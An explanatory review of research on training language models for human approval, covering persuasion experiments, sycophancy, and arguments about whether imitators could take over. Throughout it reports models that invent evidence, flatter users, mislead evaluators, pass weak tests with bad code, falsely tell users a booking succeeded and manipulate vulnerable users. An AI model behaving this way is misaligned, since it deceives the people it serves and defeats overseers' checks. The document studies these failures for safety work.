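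A reward model can make better use of the same data. Fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce everything in the successful conversations, including what they share with unsuccessful ones. A reward model learns what distinguishes the two, and the developer can apply that small difference at every turn by using the reward model to choose the best of 12 replies. Hackenburg and colleagues found that this raised the small Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or exceeded that of an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

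The reward model helped developers' finished chatbots, such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, much less, adding an average of 0.63 points across two experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these chatbots give more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variety to choose from.

### Are false claims more persuasive?

Selecting for persuasion could lower accuracy because lies persuade better than the truth, or because whatever makes a conversation persuasive also produces mistakes. In the first case, any filter for persuasive text would favor lies, but if mistakes are only a side effect, a developer could remove them without making the text less persuasive.

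Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether false claims make a model more persuasive by telling Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information. Its share of inaccurate claims was 2.51 percentage points higher than when it was told to provide lots of facts and evidence, and it was 0.73 points less persuasive, a difference that was not significant. The test was fairly weak because the instruction made the model only slightly less accurate. But they also compared all the conditions in their experiments and found that inaccurate claims did not increase persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims.

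Their evidence therefore suggests that the inaccuracy was a side effect. The instruction to provide facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight they tried, but it also made the most persuasive models less accurate. Under this instruction, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the others. The share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. A model pushed to keep producing facts seems to include more doubtful ones.

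Extra claims can't fully explain the reward model's effect. It added 1.15 claims to the average conversation with the Llama models. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim went with a gain of about 0.30 points, so 1.15 claims would account for only 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain. The replies it selected must also have had better arguments, or something else that listeners responded to. The 0.30 estimate comes from comparing whole instructions, so it may not hold exactly for single replies.

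A developer's other training can make a large difference to how persuasive a model is. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4o that they think were the same size and differed only in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. The August 2024 version moved people by 8.62 points and the March 2025 version by 11.76. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.50 points more persuasive, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.53 percentage points lower. The researchers estimate that using 100 times as much computing power for the initial training would add only 3.19 points.

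The comparison shows that a company can make a model much more persuasive and much less accurate between two releases, but it doesn't show which part of the training caused the change. People's ratings may be responsible, since developers often use them in post-training. However, OpenAI's methods are not public, and many parts of the training may have changed at once.

### A study that found a gain from imitation

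*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the result for fine-tuning. The researchers began with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that another developer had altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write persuasive text, so they first trained it on web pages about conspiracy theories. They then fine-tuned it on arguments that the AI company Anthropic had collected for a study of persuasion. Finally, they used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of texts to favor the better one, in this case the argument that had changed a reader's opinion more.

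In the study, 835 people in the United States read one text on each of ten issues, such as whether Washington, DC should become a state. They rated their agreement before and after each text. The models received each participant's profile and tailored their texts to it. A control group read a single neutral sentence on each issue.

| Source of the text | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Neutral sentence | 0.056 |
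| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| Llama after conspiracy training | 0.103 |
| Llama after conspiracy training and persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| Llama after all three stages | 0.185 |

Fine-tuning on arguments raised the change from 0.103 to 0.178, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimization, which trains on comparisons, added almost nothing (0.03 standard deviations), even though selection with a reward model had succeeded. So imitation worked for Dalmiere and colleagues but not for Hackenburg and colleagues.

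The two studies probably disagree about imitation because they started from different models. Hackenburg and colleagues compared their fine-tuned models with ordinary chat models that could already argue a case when told to. Dalmiere and colleagues compared theirs with a model that had just been trained on conspiracy websites to turn a title into a web page. The next stage of training taught it to argue for a given claim, which is the task the experiment tested. Learning that task should make a model more persuasive, even if the arguments it copied were mediocre.

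The researchers also fine-tuned on Anthropic's collection without filtering for arguments that had changed people's minds. The resulting gain is therefore evidence that a model can learn to persuade by copying arguments, but not that it learns more from successful ones. Only the preference stage used information about which arguments had worked, and it added no detectable benefit.

Although the two studies' headline results differ, neither found a clear benefit from training a model on text chosen because it had persuaded someone. In both, a single person's change of opinion may have been too noisy to show which text was better. The preference stage also reused the same collection of arguments, so the model may already have learned most of what it could from them. Dalmiere and colleagues point out that their failure to find a difference doesn't prove the two versions were equally persuasive.

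In this experiment, GPT-4 wrote tailored texts meant to persuade, but they moved people no further than a single neutral sentence did. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by about 7 points out of 100, judging from how much more effective its conversations were. Perhaps GPT-4 handled the first experiment's topics or instructions badly, but the mismatch raises doubts about what that experiment's other scores mean.

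Dalmiere and colleagues also did not preregister the study, and their data violated several assumptions of the planned analysis. The argument-trained model's advantage shrank as initial agreement rose, from 0.146 for people with low initial agreement to 0.075 for those in the middle and 0.019 for those who already agreed. This pattern is plausible because people who already agree have little room to move, but it means the average gain would differ for another set of people or issues.

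### Text that had collected likes

Most proposals for filtered imitation would use approval rather than measures of persuasion such as deltas and changes in opinion. Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, came closer to those proposals by training a model on likes. They collected 180 million tweets from company accounts and found about 1.57 million pairs in which the same company had posted nearly the same message twice within 45 days but received very different numbers of likes. Because the account and the period were the same, the wording (or the picture) was more likely to explain the difference.

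Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters, was trained on several tasks at once. It learned to rewrite a less-liked tweet as the better-liked one, to predict how many likes a tweet would get, and to write a tweet for a given account, date and number of likes. The last task uses the labeling method described earlier. After training, the model could produce new versions of tweets it hadn't seen.

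The researchers compared tweets by different authors head to head and calculated Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

| Author of the tweet | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The company, better-liked version | 1357 |
| Trained model, after three rounds of rewriting | 1304 |
| GPT-4o | 1251 |
| GPT-4 | 1213 |
| The company, less-liked version | 979 |
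| The same model before training | 877 |

Based on these ratings, the model's tweets would have beaten the better human-written company tweets in about 6% of comparisons before training and about 42% after. The small model overtook much larger ones and came close to those human-written tweets just by learning from likes.

On two of the tasks, the trained model rated higher than the better-liked human tweets. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that training on more persuasive content could take a model beyond the human level. But the leads were only 2 and 14 points, which correspond to winning about 50% and 52% of comparisons, so the model and the human tweets were practically tied.

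The judge in this contest was also an AI model, which Singh and colleagues trained on the same collection of tweets, including those set aside for testing. It picked the better-liked tweet of a pair about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the writer and the judge learned from the same likes, they may make the same mistakes, in which case the judge would favor tweets that real readers wouldn't like. The results show that a model can learn the patterns that go with likes, but they don't establish how many likes its tweets would get.

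Singh and colleagues' results are far from showing persuasion. The researchers use the word for any rise in engagement, including likes, but people can like a phone company's tweet without buying a phone. The experiment also didn't measure whether the trained model's tweets were accurate. It supports one part of the critics' case, that appeal is easy to learn from approval data, but doesn't show how much competence a model gains or loses in the process.

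### Popular tweets and reasoning

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, measured how competent models were after training on popular text. They took four open models already trained as assistants, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and trained them further on tweets drawn from about a million posts. In the main experiment, one set contained short, popular tweets, with fewer than 30 tokens (words or word fragments) and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes combined. The comparison set contained tweets with more than 100 tokens and no engagement. Each set had about 1.2 million tokens. All the models then received the same brief training in following instructions.

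The cutoff of 500 selected the most popular 3% of tweets. The table shows how Llama 3 8B scored as the researchers varied the mixture. The first test consists of hard science questions from school exams, with an instruction to think step by step. The second requires finding and combining information in long documents. The last measures how readily the model follows harmful instructions, so a lower score is better.

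| Training tweets that were short and popular | Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | Long documents (RULER) | Harmful compliance (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tweets of either kind | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Accuracy fell steadily as the share of popular tweets rose, so the drop is less likely to be an accident of one training run. A 20% share did almost no more harm than ignored tweets alone. But ignored tweets alone also made the model worse on all three tests, so the fairest way to measure the damage from popular tweets is to compare with the 0% row rather than the untouched model.

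This experiment changed length and popularity together, so length alone could have caused the damage. Xing and colleagues therefore repeated it, choosing tweets by popularity alone or by length alone. In the popularity test, the model trained on popular tweets got 54.1% of the science questions right, compared with 70.7% for the one trained on ignored tweets. In the length test, the scores were 65.2% for short tweets and 75.2% for long ones. Popularity therefore affected reasoning more than length did. Length had the larger effect on harmful compliance, with a gap of about 29 points, compared with about 6 for popularity.

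That is the most direct evidence here that a popularity filter can make a model less competent. In the earlier arithmetic, a filter lowered competence only if pleasing answers were usually the bad ones, which looked unlikely for a forum. Tweets may be different, though not necessarily because the popular ones were less accurate. A joke or a slogan isn't inaccurate, but it contains no reasoning for a model to copy.

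The models' mistakes support this explanation. When Xing and colleagues sorted the wrong answers on the science test, they found that most contained no reasoning, even though the models had been told to think first. After training on short, popular tweets, the share was 84%. Models trained on those tweets scored 14.9 points below models trained on long, ignored ones when told to reason, but only 4.6 points below (41.6% against 46.2%) without that instruction. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from the models learning to write short replies and losing the habit of working things out, more than from a loss of facts.

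The damage was hard to undo. The researchers tried training the damaged model on up to 50,000 examples of following instructions, and on ordinary web text, but its best score on the science questions was still 17.3 points below the original model's. Six rounds of critiques from a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, reduced the skipped reasoning to about the original level. When the damaged model critiqued its own answers, it made more errors.

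These results may not apply directly to upvoted forum answers. The models were small and had already finished their training as assistants, so the tweets may have disrupted skills that a model trained from the start on mixed text would keep. The researchers separated length from popularity in only one of the four models. Their measure of popularity also counted replies and quotes, which can be hostile. On the imaginary forum, the reply about church windows that started a 300-comment quarrel would have passed this filter despite its score of minus 40. Likes also depend on fame, so a celebrity's tweet can pass 500 likes whatever it says, while a useful tweet from an unknown account can get none.

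Forum answers also have to explain something, which most tweets don't. A baker who explains why bread won't rise has to connect a cause to a result, so a reader who upvotes the answer is at least rewarding text that contains an explanation. Copying such answers could teach a model to reason even if voters were poor at picking out the accurate ones.

Xing and colleagues' other filter gives some support to this idea. They had GPT-4o-mini separate thoughtful, informative tweets from clickbait, exaggeration and superficial posts, and three human judges agreed with its choices 76% of the time. Llama scored 76.6% on the science questions after training on the better tweets and 67.7% after training on the worse ones, compared with 77.2% with no tweets at all. Filtering by content therefore avoided nearly all the damage to reasoning that came with popularity. It did much less for safety, because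 the score for harmful compliance rose from 61.4 to 83.8 even after training on the better tweets. Xing and colleagues also cite *LIMA* (2023), among other studies, as evidence that a small amount of high-quality data is enough to align a model's replies with human preferences.

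## Does copying approved text differ from optimizing for approval?

A developer can use approval to choose which texts a model copies, or to reward the model for what it writes. The main difference is who writes the texts being judged, and the second use has a much stronger effect. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on persuasive conversations had no detectable effect on persuasion, while using a reward model to choose among new replies clearly increased it.

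### Who writes the candidates

In one pass of filtered imitation on the imaginary forum, people write and vote on all million answers before training begins. If the trained model later writes something readers love, their approval doesn't make it more likely to write that again.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself. Readers or a reward model score them, training makes high-scoring answers more likely, and the model writes another batch. Suppose no baker in the archive ever told an asker that their instincts are excellent and their next loaf is certain to be perfect. A filter can't select that answer, but the model might write it by chance in one draft out of 10,000. If it scores well, it will tend to appear more often in the next batch and receive more reward.

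Best-of-n selection also scores new text, but it leaves the model unchanged. Choosing the best of 12 drafts can make a given reply at most 12 times as likely as it would be in a single draft, however high it scores.

If $R(x)$ is the score of a text *x*, the two kinds of training look for parameters $\theta$ that maximize different things:

$$\text{imitation: } \sum_{x \,\in\, \text{kept texts}} \log \pi_\theta(x) \qquad\quad \text{reinforcement learning: } \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}[R(x)]$$

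The texts in the first expression come from the archive and stay the same throughout training. Those in the second come from the model, so they change as the model does. To raise the average score, the training procedure adjusts the parameters in this direction:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}[R(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

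If *R* is 1 for texts that pass a test and 0 for the rest, the right side is the adjustment for imitating the model's own passing texts. Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail score is therefore filtered imitation in which the model generates a new batch of texts after every small adjustment. A developer who filters a model's outputs and retrains it on the ones that pass is partway between plain imitation and reinforcement learning.

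### Repeating the filter

Suppose readers vote on the trained model's answers, and the developer keeps the top 10% and trains the model on those. With exact copying, a single filter that keeps a fraction *q* can make a text at most 1/*q* times as frequent. After *k* rounds, the limit is

$$Q_k(x) \le \frac{D(x)}{q^k}$$

Three rounds of keeping the top 10% can therefore make a text up to 1,000 times as common as it was among the original human answers. A trick that appeared in one answer in a million could then appear in one in 1,000, and after six rounds it could appear in every answer.

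Repetition explains only part of the difference. If the copies were exact and the scores never changed, three rounds that each keep 10% of answers would give the same result as one filter that keeps 0.1%. But the archive is finite, and a filter that keeps one answer in a million would leave a single answer on this forum, which is too little to train on. A model can write another million answers for each round, so the developer can keep selecting for as long as people or a reward model will score them.

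Real copies are also inexact. A model that has learned from charming answers will sometimes write one slightly more charming than any it saw, and people can pick it in the next vote. Animal breeders similarly produce animals better than any in the original herd by choosing among offspring that differ from their parents.

Each round also collects new votes. Like showing an answer to several groups of readers, this reduces the effect of luck but still favors whatever readers reliably like, including what they like for bad reasons.

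### One round on a model's own writing

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested rejection fine-tuning, a method between copying approved text and optimizing for approval. It involves sampling a model's own outputs, keeping the preferred ones and training the model to reproduce them. They used it on two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, which wrote sales pitches, election campaign statements and social media posts.

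For each of 1,024 real products, candidates or news articles, the model wrote two versions of a text. GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 people with different biographies, who each chose the version they preferred. The researchers trained the model on the majority's choice, along with the reasoning the model had written before it. They also tried text feedback, which additionally trains the model to predict what the simulated people thought of both versions.

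They compared the trained models with the originals on new products, candidates and articles, and had GPT-4o check each text for harmful content. The win rates in the table show how often simulated people preferred the trained model's text. The other columns show the share of texts with misleading product claims or, for elections and social media, disinformation.

| Task and model | Win rate, rejection fine-tuning | Win rate, text feedback | Misleading texts before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
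|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.1% | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 56.3% | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4% | 53.0% | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.2% | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 55.4% | 57.5% | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.8% | 52.4% | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

The paper's abstract gives a more alarming impression, partly because it combines results from different models and training methods. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure is for Llama with rejection fine-tuning and the second is for Llama with text feedback. Rejection fine-tuning raised Llama's deceptive marketing by only 5.7%, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.41%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation.

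In the paper's social media task, Qwen's posts won 57.5% of comparisons with text feedback, and disinformation rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. That is about 17 posts in 1,024 rising to 49, an increase too large to dismiss as chance. Llama's posts also became more popular, but their disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. So optimizing for an audience's approval doesn't always make a model produce more false claims, even on the same task.

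Many of the other changes are small. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 to 15 in 1,024 after rejection fine-tuning, which could easily be chance. The researchers averaged three runs of the checker but did not report repeating the training, so it's unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

El and Zou also repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Misleading sales claims and populist rhetoric rose with both models, both methods and both audiences, so those results seem fairly robust. The disinformation result seems less robust, because when Qwen was trained by rejection fine-tuning, the method closest to filtered imitation, its social media disinformation rose by 139% with the first audience but fell by 12% with the second.

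If a model copies its selected texts exactly, keeping the better of two texts can at most double how often a kind of text appears. Qwen's disinformation rose by a factor of 2.4 with rejection fine-tuning. The excess over two could be chance, but even a doubling would require the audience to prefer the false post almost every time. More likely, the model learned a broader habit, such as adding vivid details, and applied it where it had no facts to support them.

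One sales example fits this explanation. The original model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention its material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it mentioned soft silicone, which the product description never did. The simulated buyers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't tell that this detail was invented. El and Zou point out that real people can use outside knowledge and penalize invented details.

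Human participants shown pairs of product descriptions preferred those from Llama trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the 55.9% among simulated buyers. This is good evidence that the gain in appeal was real. It doesn't show that training on real people's choices would cause the same harms, and the participants did not judge the election or social media texts.

### Rewarding a change of belief

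*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, October 2026) used full reinforcement learning with persuasion as the reward. Qwen models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters acted as prosecutors in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and a larger Qwen model acted as a juror. Over three rounds, the prosecutor argued from a fixed list of evidence, and the juror reported a probability that the defendant was guilty. The reward was almost entirely the rise in that probability, with a small bonus for the correct format.

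The models became far more persuasive. When a stubborn juror began at a 10% probability of guilt, the smaller model raised that probability by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after 100 training steps. The larger model's average gain rose from 37 points to 86. But the smaller model also invented more evidence, going from about one piece per trial to more than six. In one theft case, it cited surveillance video from a pub, although the court records end in 1913.

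The researchers tracked 11 tactics they considered misaligned, including inventing evidence, distorting it and telling the juror what to believe. The number of these tactics per trial rose by more than 25%. Both models also invented more when they tried to sell a house viewing or give nutrition advice, which they had not trained to do.

Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes of belief, but several dishonest ones had some of the strongest associations, and the reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest tactics. Lying also carried little risk, because the juror's instructions said that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. The juror therefore had little reason to doubt a pub video. The prosecutor's instructions asked for honesty, but the reward didn't enforce it. The experiment shows what can happen with a very trusting audience,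 and a juror able to check the evidence might have produced different behavior.

Some of the inventions may have been mistakes. Wei and colleagues showed the models their own invented claims and asked whether the claims were true. As training went on, the models became worse at spotting the inventions, even though these became easier to spot. The models also made more errors when asked in the middle of a trial than when asked outside it.

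As one remedy, the researchers tried a form of filtered imitation. Before the reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the models on 614 conversations that contained none of the 11 tactics and came from either the same Qwen model or GPT-5.4-mini. This reduced the misaligned tactics per trial by 16% to 45%, depending on the model and the source. Reinforcement learning on belief alone then brought many of these tactics back, although the models that had copied GPT-5.4-mini remained more honest than those without the fine-tuning.

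Imitation made these models more honest, and optimizing for persuasion undid much of the improvement. But the researchers had filtered the conversations for honesty, not for success with the juror, so the result doesn't show whether copying only the most convincing conversations would also have been safe.

Subtracting a penalty for each misaligned tactic from the reward worked better. After 200 steps, these tactics had fallen by 56.7% in the smaller model and 55.3% in the larger one. Adding the GPT-5.4-mini conversations increased the reductions to 72.1% and 60.5%. The penalty also limited the gain in persuasion, which was only about a quarter without the extra conversations, and 31.0% and 48.5% with them. Coercive tactics fell more than false or distorted claims did.

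Teaching the models to recognize invented evidence changed their behavior much less. They became almost perfect at identifying it but used about as many misaligned tactics as before. This suggests that better knowledge alone would not stop a model from inventing claims that its training still rewards.

The larger Qwen model acted as both juror and checker. People who reviewed 30 of the conversations agreed with its verdicts on tactics 95% of the time, so the counts seem reasonably reliable. The simulated juror is the weaker part of the experiment, and the researchers acknowledge that real people may respond differently.

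### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a GPT-4o update to users on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI says it first fine-tunes a model on ideal responses written by people or other models, which is imitation. It then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

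This is evidence that training on user approval can make a widely used model more sycophantic, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's "early assessment" is that the changes may have caused the problem together, though each had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI's shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

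User approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the model. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it, while some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company went with the users' reaction.

The same could happen to a developer who uses only filtered imitation. Suppose the developer trains 20 models with slightly different filters and releases the one that users like best. No model has learned from feedback on its own writing, but the developer has used approval to select among new outputs. The effect is limited because choosing one model from 20 is far weaker selection than thousands of training steps, but repeating the choice with every release would strengthen it.

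### Earlier experiments with evaluators and users

Two experiments from 2024 help separate the effect of optimizing for approval from the other changes in a commercial update. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) took models trained by imitation and applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model according to human judgments or a stand-in for them. One model had learned to copy human arguments, and its task was to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. The other had learned from correct solutions and wrote programs.

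The researchers then paid people to judge whether the outputs were right, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The evaluators did not know which version of the model they were judging. The table shows the change in how often they approved an output, and how often they accepted a wrong one.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong outputs accepted, imitation only | Wrong outputs accepted, after reinforcement learning |
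|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on public votes between chatbots | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, but the models became better at seeming right to human judges. The votes in the first row are the closest to an approval signal like upvotes, because they came from members of the public who compared chatbots' answers.

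Like the imitators, the optimized models invented evidence, but theirs was more convincing and their arguments were more consistent. Their programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests that evaluators wrote. In one case, evaluators caught the fault in the imitator's program, which passed 58.3% of all the tests, but accepted the optimized model's program, which passed only 26.8%.

Copying people was not enough to prevent misleading answers. The imitation column shows that evaluators accepted more than 40% of the imitators' wrong answers to the reading questions. Optimization raised that rate by about 24 points. This is the most direct comparison of the two methods with human judges, but it did not include a model that imitates only the arguments evaluators had approved. That model's rate might have been anywhere between the two.

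Wen and colleagues also rewarded the models for being correct and evaluated them on 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, but approval rose only slightly or fell. The reading model received no reward for its explanations, so even its right answers often left evaluators unsure. Reinforcement learning with a better score did not have the same effect, so the problem came from what the researchers rewarded.

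In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The main model, Llama 3 8B, had already received safety training and initially behaved well in nearly all cases, but harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In one task, a booking tool always failed without the simulated users seeing it, and the model learned to tell them their booking had succeeded.

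In a task resembling therapy, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behavior. The model also learned to encourage such behavior in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations might miss the problem, and standard tests for sycophancy did not detect it.

The model produced slightly more rewarding manipulative replies by chance, and repeated training compounded these small gains until such replies became common. The training method had no special way of searching for them. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found similar results with a variant of expert iteration, which usually means that a model generates outputs, imitates the best of them and repeats the process. Repeatedly imitating filtered outputs may therefore go wrong in much the same way as other methods of optimization.

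Filtering out harmful conversations before each round helped in some tasks but not others. When another AI model removed conversations in which the booking assistant lied, the assistant learned to talk users out of booking. The users were all simulated, and the researchers chose situations where they expected problems. The experiment shows that repeated feedback can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would with real users.

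### How much carries over to a single pass?

The size of these effects shouldn't carry over. Suppose 1% of forum answers contain invented evidence, and all of them pass a filter that keeps the most popular 10%. A model that copied the kept answers exactly would invent evidence in 10% of its own answers. Against the stubborn juror, reinforcement learning pushed the share of trials with invented evidence to nearly 100%.

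The audience's blind spot still affects copied text. A reader who can't tell that a watch case isn't silicone will approve of the claim that it is, whether a person or a model wrote it. The insecure code on Stack Overflow became popular this way, without any optimization by a model. Filtering once for approval can make existing faults that people like more common, but it can't search for new ones.

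Targeting individual users is less of a concern with copying. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the model was rated by the user it was talking to, so it gained by identifying users who were easy to please. On a forum, most votes come from onlookers. A model could still copy people who exploit gullible askers, but only if the archive contained such answers and onlookers approved of them.

But a developer can't always tell how many rounds have already happened. The Zurich team's AI accounts earned upvotes on Reddit before the forum's users knew about them. If a developer now trains on popular Reddit comments, some of those comments may come from models that were themselves trained to win approval. The developer would make only one pass, but the model would be copying text that others had already optimized. To keep the limit that comes from human writing, the developer would have to use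 an archive from before such models were common or check who wrote each comment.

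## Would a model held to the best of human output be safe?

Suppose a developer takes an archive written only by people, filters it once by votes, and trains a model to imitate what remains. Whether the model is safe depends on which danger we mean. The most developed safety argument concerns human extinction, and it has little bearing on the danger that the model leaves many people confident in false beliefs.

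### The case for imitation

Cohen and Hutter published their argument in *AI Magazine* in November 2025. It has four premises:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans who gained it would accept human extinction.
3. A system that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one.
4. A highly advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well.

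Anyone who expects an imitator to cause extinction therefore has to explain how training it to resemble people could make it so unlike them. Cohen and Hutter reply to six proposed explanations, most of which involve a part of the imitator pursuing its own goal.

| Argument | How the imitator would become dangerous | Cohen and Hutter's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Attention director | Good prediction needs a part that decides what to attend to. That part has a goal, and controlling humanity would help it. | The part has only ever affected a calculation that ends with the prediction, so it has no reason to consider effects on the outside world. |
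| Cartesian demon | The imitator concludes that intelligent beings are broadcasting its data, and it copies the harmful "mistakes" they insert. | A simpler explanation fits the same data without the beings. |
| Simplicity of optimality | "Achieve the goal" is a simpler rule than "achieve it as a human would", so the imitator learns the simpler one. | Nobody in the data pursues goals by first taking over the world, so the simpler rule fits badly. |
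| Character destiny | The imitator treats its text as a story about a superintelligent AI and continues the plot. | The human author it imitates doesn't know how to take over the world, so the story contains no working plan. |
| Rational subroutine | To imitate people who plan, the imitator must contain a planner, which will plan to take control. | The imitator uses the plan only to predict what a person would do, and nothing carries it out. |
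| Deceptive alignment | A hidden planner imitates people during training so that it survives, then pursues its own goal. | The planner adds nothing to the accuracy of the imitation, so training tends to wear it away. |

Cohen and Hutter are least certain about the last reply, because it depends on how developers build future models. They also limit their conclusion to imitators. They think systems trained to plan over the long term are much riskier, and they want regulators to treat the two kinds of system differently.

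One objection to the second premise is that nobody has ever had total control over humanity, so there is no data on what a person would do with it. Defenders reply that even a tyrant would want subjects, and that many imitators would exist at once, so no single one would suddenly gain such power. The first reply supports the claim about extinction but does not rule out tyranny. The second relies on a balance of power between AI systems, which is a separate assumption from good imitation.

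### What an approval filter changes

Filtering the archive once leaves most of the argument for safety intact, because a filter removes texts and adds none. If nobody in the archive took over the world, nobody in the top 1% did either. An exact copy of the top 1% can express a rare attitude, such as welcoming human extinction, at most 100 times as often as people did, and writing such a sentence is very different from acting on it.

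The filter does more to weaken the idea that the model will behave like a person. Each answer may look human, but no single person could produce well-liked answers so consistently. Our knowledge of how individual people behave is therefore a poorer guide to the model, though this doesn't make extinction likely.

Cohen and Hutter's reply about optimality also needs to change when the data is filtered by approval. They consider a dataset of only perfectly planned actions, from which an imitator couldn't distinguish human planning from perfect planning. They answer that it is unclear how anyone could build such a dataset, because people can't recognize perfect plans. But people easily recognize what they approve of, and an approval filter collects it. A model could therefore learn "write what readers approve of" as the rule behind its data.

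A model that faithfully copies the best of human output would win approval as people have, with jokes, explanations and flattery. A good imitator could tell these apart from text more appealing than any person has written, which gives some protection against superhuman persuasion. That protection is much weaker if the developer labels the training answers with approval scores and then asks for a score that none of them earned.

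The argument also doesn't cover damage to people's judgment. Human authors include con artists, propagandists and people who sincerely recommend useless medicine. A model that imitated them perfectly and misled millions of readers would be consistent with all four premises.

### Approval in hindsight

Some supporters of imitation base their safety argument on human approval. They would train a model to answer questions as people do, then ask it which action is best. They expect the model to name the action that people will consider best in hindsight, because its training answers reflect human judgment. They argue that this action differs little from the one that really is best, and that following the model's advice is no more dangerous than making the decision ourselves.

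They contrast this with a system that maximizes a measurement. If a developer rewards a system for high readings on a brain scanner that measures happiness, the system may do best by tampering with the scanner. A model that only predicts human judgments has no such incentive, provided it doesn't try to make its predictions come true.

How small the gap is depends on whether people learn what happened. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In one of their experiments, students answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. In the first four discussions, the researchers had the adviser defend the right answers for some students and wrong answers for others. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer the student had been very sure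 of. The table shows how many students gave up that answer.

| What students learned after each conversation | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 67% | 21% |
| Nothing | 38% | 48% |

Students who saw the correct answers learned to distrust the bad adviser. Those who didn't see them followed the bad adviser at least as often as the good one, though the 10-point difference could be chance. In an earlier experiment with questions students were unsure about, 61% still followed an adviser after seeing it get four answers wrong. Flattery was the strategy most associated with success across the experiments.

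The participants were psychology undergraduates with nothing at stake, and people might be more careful with their own money. But Jones and colleagues point out that feedback outside the laboratory is often worse. The results of career or financial advice may take years to appear and may have many causes. Some historical and political questions never get a decisive answer.

The model's advice can also affect the hindsight. Write *a* for an action. A plain predictor picks the action with the highest value of the first expression below, and a system that takes account of its own influence uses the second:

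$$P(\text{people later judge } a \text{ best}) \qquad\quad P(\text{people later judge } a \text{ best} \mid \text{the model recommends } a)$$

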